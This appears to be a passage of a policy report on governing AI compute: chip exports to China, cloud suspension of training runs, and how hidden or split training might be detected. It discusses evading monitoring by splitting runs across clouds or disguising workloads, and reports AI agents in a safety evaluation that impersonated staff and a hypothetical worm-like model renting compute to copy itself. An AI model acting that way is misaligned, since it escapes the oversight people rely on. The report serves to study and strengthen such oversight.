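| BIS approved | 879,000 | The same data |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
| Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report, July 2026 |
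| Arrived on the mainland | About 10,000 for each of several companies | Unnamed people, November 2026 |

The first two figures, which cover both Nvidia and AMD, come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of the requested chips, which is still six times Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of smuggling for all of 2024. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. Commerce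 replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements. The approvals only permit the chips to be shipped, though McGuire sometimes describes them as already shipped.

Beijing has restricted Nvidia chip sales to China more tightly than Washington has. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Beijing has withheld approval for large imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so the stockpile there, if it exists, is already beyond the point where BIS could stop a shipment. Only China's import policy now keeps it out of mainland data centres.

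The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At Megaspeed's average price of $34,000, that would be about 70,000 chips. Kessler had told Congress in July that exports were minimal. Either the unnamed sources overstated the stockpile, or most of it still belonged to Nvidia or a middleman.

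Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt may reflect Beijing's restrictions, the political pressure on Nvidia, or both. The January rule was still the basis for licensing two days later, when Commerce defended it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

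The rule shows that a government can steer a supplier's allocation without running its sales, but also that buyers can easily get around a limit on one product by ordering another. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US export rules, for a total of more than $35 billion. Smugglers also profit from scarcity. By late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

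### Suspending a training run

A cloud provider's strongest control action is to stop a customer's work by revoking the customer's credentials or disconnecting the machines. It is harder to establish whether the provider is allowed to do this and who could instruct it to.

Standard contracts give cloud providers a good deal of freedom to suspend customers. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately on notice if it decides that the customer's use threatens security, could expose Amazon to liability or breaches the agreement. Google's cloud terms generally give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its usage policy but allow immediate suspension in an emergency or when the law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may well protect them better, since a developer that has promised to spend $100 billion is unlikely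 to accept standard terms.

Neither standard contract plainly covers a model that has become dangerous during training. A cloud provider could argue that an AI agent attacking other computers threatens security. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had only skipped an evaluation, and a provider that stopped a lawful training run could face a very large claim for damages.

No US federal statute appears to explicitly empower officials to order a cloud provider to halt a domestic developer's training run on safety grounds. The Defense Production Act has let presidents direct private capacity to national defence, but Congress designed it to secure supplies, not to stop research. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. Governor Gavin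 Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which became law a year later, omitted that requirement.

Export law reaches some foreign customers through the November 2026 rule on remote access. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule allows 90 days for existing arrangements, which is reasonable notice for moving a business but too long to be of use in an emergency.

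A sudden stop would do limited damage to a training run because developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. They do this because large clusters often break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, yet still spent over 90% of the time training. A cloud provider could therefore pause a run for a day with fairly little harm to the model, though the delay could disrupt the schedule.

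Suspension is a weak way to end a project because a developer with a copy of the same checkpoints elsewhere can resume on another cloud. OpenAI, for example, rents from at least four providers. Suspension works as an emergency stop only if every supplier suspends service, or if the run is so large that no other supplier has room for it.

### Cut-offs that have happened

No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier developer's training run for safety reasons. Providers have cut off other important customers, and one deleted a customer's cloud environment by mistake.

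| Customer and supplier | What happened | Notice and aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network, and Amazon (January 2021) | Amazon suspended it over posts encouraging violence | Just over a day's notice; offline for about five weeks |
| UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and Google (May 2024) | A blank setting in an internal tool led Google's system to delete the fund's private cloud | No notice; more than 600,000 members lost online access for about a week |
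| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, and Microsoft (July 2025) | Microsoft suspended services after the EU imposed sanctions on the part-Russian-owned company | Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored service after about eight days |
| An Israeli military intelligence unit and Microsoft (September 2025) | Microsoft disabled some services after the Guardian reported mass surveillance of Palestinians | About seven weeks after the report |

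The Parler case shows that a US court may let a quick suspension stand. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service, citing the contract's suspension clause. The Israeli case is closer to what oversight of a developer would need, because Microsoft found support for the allegations in its own business records without reading the customer's data. But Microsoft was slow to act, and according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report.

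The Nayara case shows that suppliers may withdraw service for political reasons. The refiner supplies a notable share of India's fuel, and it complained that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act. Anthropic, a frontier developer, faced a similar threat in February 2026 after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so the directive, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from nearly all its computing power. The three companies kept working with Anthropic, and a federal judge in California blocked the directive in March while the case continued.

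That threat concerned a developer's refusal to loosen restrictions on its models. People who want suppliers to have an emergency stop need to consider that a government might use it to punish developers for being cautious.

A justified suspension can also cause harm. If a developer runs its models on one cloud and its monitoring software on another, a suspension by the second would leave the models running unmonitored. Suspending the whole company would also interrupt safety research and end investigators' best chance of observing the problem as it happens. Hospitals and public agencies that rely on the developer's models would immediately lose access to them. Cloud failures can spread widely, as in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted thousands of services around the world for much of a day, including British banks and the UK tax authority.

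A graded stop would avoid some of this. The cloud provider could first block new training jobs and preserve the checkpoints, while leaving monitoring and public services running, and go further only if the danger required it. The provider would need to know before an emergency what each machine does, so the developer would have to label the machines and keep the labels accurate.

### Concentration through contracts

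Competition lawyers also worry that these agreements let a company gain influence over a rival without buying it. The company can take a minority stake, supply the rival's computing power and require the rival to spend much of the investment on its cloud services, which leaves regulators no merger to block. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that some gave the cloud companies consultation and control rights, access to sensitive information and commitments to spend on their services. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to obtain computing power.

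Defenders of these contracts argue that they pay for data centres that nobody would otherwise build, and that the leading developers have become less dependent on any one supplier. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing needs in October 2025, and OpenAI now buys from Microsoft's rivals. Britain's competition authority concluded that it had no grounds to investigate any of the three partnerships as mergers. It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but not that it had gained control.

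OpenAI and Anthropic can play suppliers against one another, but a small laboratory that can't pay a billion-dollar deposit is less able to. However, the five leading developers used less than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they had not taken most of the supply. How long smaller developers wait for large clusters, and what they pay, would be better evidence of their access to compute than the size of the largest deals.

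Competition policy also conflicts with emergency stops, because the easier it is for a developer to change clouds, the less any one cloud's refusal matters. Suppliers could make a refusal effective again by agreeing to all refuse a dangerous developer, but under US antitrust law an agreement among competitors to cut off a customer can be an illegal boycott, whatever their motives. Acting on a government order would be much safer for them legally, but it would bring back the risk that Anthropic faced in February.

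## Training runs that no controller sees

A cloud provider can suspend a training run only if it knows about the run. A training run is unmonitored if it is large enough to matter for safety and no controller able to act on it knows about it. The developer's own knowledge doesn't count, since a developer always knows what it is training. A run can be unmonitored even if a few other people know about it. For example, a technician replacing a broken fan may see what the machines are doing but has no authority to stop them.

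The small model includes only governments, evaluators and known developers, so it can't represent this hazard when the developer is unknown. The larger model can, because it adds chipmakers and cloud providers, and every large run needs chips that somebody made, sold or rented. The unsafe control action is that a supplier keeps providing compute, or a government fails to order an evaluation, while a dangerous model is in training. At least four loss scenarios could lead to this, and a different piece of feedback is missing in each.

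### Four ways a run can go unseen

A developer may rent from several clouds at once. Suppose five providers each supply a fifth of the compute it needs. Each provider knows its customer and counts the chip-hours correctly, but sees a job too small to report, and nobody receives the total. This is usually called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank payment to stay below a reporting limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that it will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. A split run is not suspicious in itself, because honest developers also split their work. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

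A developer that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to count its chip-hours. The government knows the company and can see the buildings, but it has no independent measurement of what the chips are doing and relies on the company's own reports. The small model can partly describe this case because it already has a box for the developer. Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that an AI company shouldn't escape a provider's duties by classing its own use of chips as internal.

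Diverted chips may end up in a data centre that no seller knows about. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists smuggling among the ways Chinese developers try to make up for their shortage of computing power. The seller believes the chips are in Malaysia and gets no feedback about where they really are or who is using them. The Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 probably held at least 11,000 chips. If those chips matched H100s and worked as one cluster, they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's legal threshold, in about four weeks. No public evidence shows that anyone has used them together. Chinese-made chips pose a separate problem. Outsiders may well notice a data centre full of them, but none of the suppliers in the model can shut it down.

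One model can also be trained at many distant sites linked only by ordinary internet connections. The sites may have different owners, so the bills need not all be in one name. An inspector who visited one site would find a modest cluster doing a modest amount of work, but would get no feedback showing that it was connected to the others.

### How long a small cluster would need

How much these scenarios matter depends on how much training a cluster can do without attracting attention. The November 2026 export rule provides a convenient size, because a data centre can serve Chinese companies without a licence up to 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 16 bits, such a cluster has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Its training time depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves in practice:

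training time = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so 10^25 operations would take about 386 days and 10^24 would take about 39 days.

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits has the same TPP, so the limit allows 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers already use 8-bit numbers in large training runs. Halving is the best case, because some steps still need more precise numbers.

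*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) sets out the legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations and to test them by simulated attack. California's SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million and has a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same threshold as President Biden's revoked order on AI. A proposed international agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations.

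| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed international agreement | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), as Epoch AI estimates | 53 years | 26 years |

One cluster at the export limit could therefore pass the EU threshold, though slowly. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months a poor use of money, and only the 8-bit run is shorter than that. Renting the chips for 386 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million. Five such clusters at five unrelated providers would need about 77 days if splitting the work added no time.

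California's threshold is much harder to cross unnoticed. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 16 bits, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw about 40 megawatts before cooling. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which the small cluster could reach in four days. A compute threshold is therefore more effective against secret frontier models than against secret specialised ones.

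### Telling training from other work

A provider or inspector who finds a large cluster still has to work out what it is doing, which billing records don't show.

Some early results look encouraging. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that other researchers built from records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing system, which were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. But Heim and colleagues caution that those researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

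In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that detects whether a chip is training a model. It uses nine standard readings that the chip reports once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. In tests on nine types of Nvidia GPU, it was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

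The classifier also flagged about 3% of other work as training. If 100 of a cloud provider's 10,000 jobs were training, the provider would get about 300 false alarms and 99 correct ones. It could avoid most false alarms by checking only very large jobs. A more basic limitation is that the readings come from the chip and its software. A cloud provider can trust them when it checks a tenant, but a regulator has less reason to trust them when the developer owns the machines.

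*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting training with a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no such regular cycle. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

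Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one worked against the method. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model.

All the power data came from a mathematical model, so the method still needs testing at a working data centre. It detects a cycle in power use, so other jobs with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Even so, the meter comes closest to the independent measurement that regulators lack when a developer owns its data centres, though it can't be used on a data centre that nobody has found.

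### Training across distant sites

Developers normally keep their chips close together because the chips exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic:

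1. Each site receives a copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps.
2. The site compresses the resulting changes and sends them to the others.
3. All the sites average the changes and begin the next round from the same model.

Sites can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites don't wait for one another, and the resulting models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones.

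The size of a training run, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least eight B200s per participant |
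| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run of its kind. The run used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but did slightly worse on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B was well behind the frontier. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train and got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Both projects recruited participants openly, so they are evidence that such training works, but not that anyone has done it in secret.

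Rahman simulated training across sites small enough to escape even the strictest proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The cost rises steeply because each additional site contributes less. The models would also be worse than conventionally trained models that used the same compute, since small sites lack the memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The simulator extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, usually in ways that disadvantage the developer, so the real costs could be lower.

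On these figures, a medium-sized company could afford a dispersed run above the EU threshold, but one above California's would cost billions of dollars and require enough chips that Nvidia and its partners should notice.

Forecasts differ on how long that will last. The compute used in internet-based runs has grown about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, dispersed training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade. The largest network it found ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about a 300th the speed of a leading data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. The two forecasts are compatible, but a government that wants to rely on visible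 data centres should not assume they will stay this informative into the late 2030s.

### Cheaper training and compute used afterwards

A common objection to all compute thresholds is that a given capability needs less and less training compute over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares Epoch AI's estimate that this requirement halves every 8 months with two other estimates, of 6 and 7.5 months. Another post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the rate is far faster. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. The small cluster that now needs more than ten years to reach that capability would then need 386 days. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how more and more actors find a dangerous capability worth acquiring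 as costs fall.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each problem. A model below the threshold might then match one above it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rapid growth in this use of computing power could undermine rules that depend on training compute. Capacity to run AI agents has already grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this approach will remain expensive because users pay for the extra computing every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. If Epoch AI is right, high running costs won't limit access to these capabilities for long.

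Defenders of thresholds can answer that frontier training compute is growing too. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to November 2026 figures from Epoch AI (2026). New capabilities should therefore still tend to appear first in the largest runs, which are the easiest to see. On this view, a threshold gives governments perhaps two years' warning before smaller developers catch up. The warning is useful only if governments act on it, for example by strengthening defences against the capability.

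As the frontier grows, a fixed threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's limit within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Raising the limit would keep the number manageable but miss more of the small, efficient runs, and lowering it would do the reverse.

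Suppliers' records will lose their value more slowly than training thresholds. A cloud provider counts chip-hours whether its customer is training a model or running one, and Heim and colleagues point out that the total limits how much of either the customer can do. Regulators could therefore set a threshold for a customer's total use and ask about the purpose only when the customer exceeds it. They would still miss a capable model that needs very little compute at any stage.

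### AI agents as cloud customers

An AI agent could rent computing power without any person deciding to do so. Egan and Heim (2023) raised this possibility in a footnote to their proposal for customer checks. Their example was a model that, like a computer worm, seeks more machines to copy itself onto. They wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity.

That check would catch an agent that invents a company, but not one that uses its employer's account. In the second case, the provider has correctly identified the customer, but the customer doesn't know what its agent has ordered. Companies can set spending limits and require human approval of new rentals without any new law, and these would provide the missing feedback.

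Public test results on this exact ability are old. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench found that models could set up rented cloud machines but struggled to pass customer identity checks. Models have improved so much since then that the second finding gives little assurance that current models would still struggle.

More recent evidence is indirect. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. It also reported that AI agents in another organisation's safety evaluation had probed its website in October and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. The impersonation is more relevant here because customer checks depend on people being who they say they are.

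Money limits what an agent could train. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million, which most companies would notice on a bill. But renting a few chips to run a copy of an existing model costs very little and would fall far below every legal threshold.

### Pooling suppliers' reports

To catch developers that spread their work over several clouds, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers report large jobs to one central body, identifying customers by code instead of by name. The body would combine a customer's jobs when they follow one another, or when they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total or the rate of computing passed a limit, the body would order an inspection.

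Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start paying attention at 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26. The resulting number of reports looks manageable. If all the world's AI chips, about 20 million H100-equivalents, ran all year at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 operations, enough for 250,000 jobs of 10^24 operations. American banks file more than 18 times that many suspicious activity reports in a year. The true number of jobs that size would be far lower because most chips do smaller ones.

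The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That is reasonable for a run of 10^26 operations, but many smaller clouds could host part of a run of 10^25. All of them would have to report, including those in countries that don't legally require it. The method also depends on recognising the same customer at each provider. A customer using five shell companies would receive five codes, and the body could link them only through shared owners or the data their jobs exchanged. Seferis and Fist accept that detection would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently. The dispersed runs they knew of when they wrote were tiny, but that is less reassuring now that Covenant-72B has been trained.

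American law doesn't yet provide for any of this. The November export rule added checks for Chinese customers, but no general requirement to report how much compute each customer uses. Providers may also fear that sharing customer data with one another would break antitrust law, and Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on this. Reporting to a government body should be legally safer for them than sharing data with competitors. But that body would then hold a record of every leading developer's training activity, which would be a target for rivals and foreign spies.

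Pooled reports would help most with detecting runs split among clouds. They could also cover a developer's own data centres if the law treated the developer as a provider and an independent meter checked its figures. They would reveal a dispersed run only if its sites were rented from providers that report. The operator of a data centre using smuggled chips would send no reports, so investigators would need other leads. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. For a hidden data centre, the whistleblower may well be a visiting repair technician.
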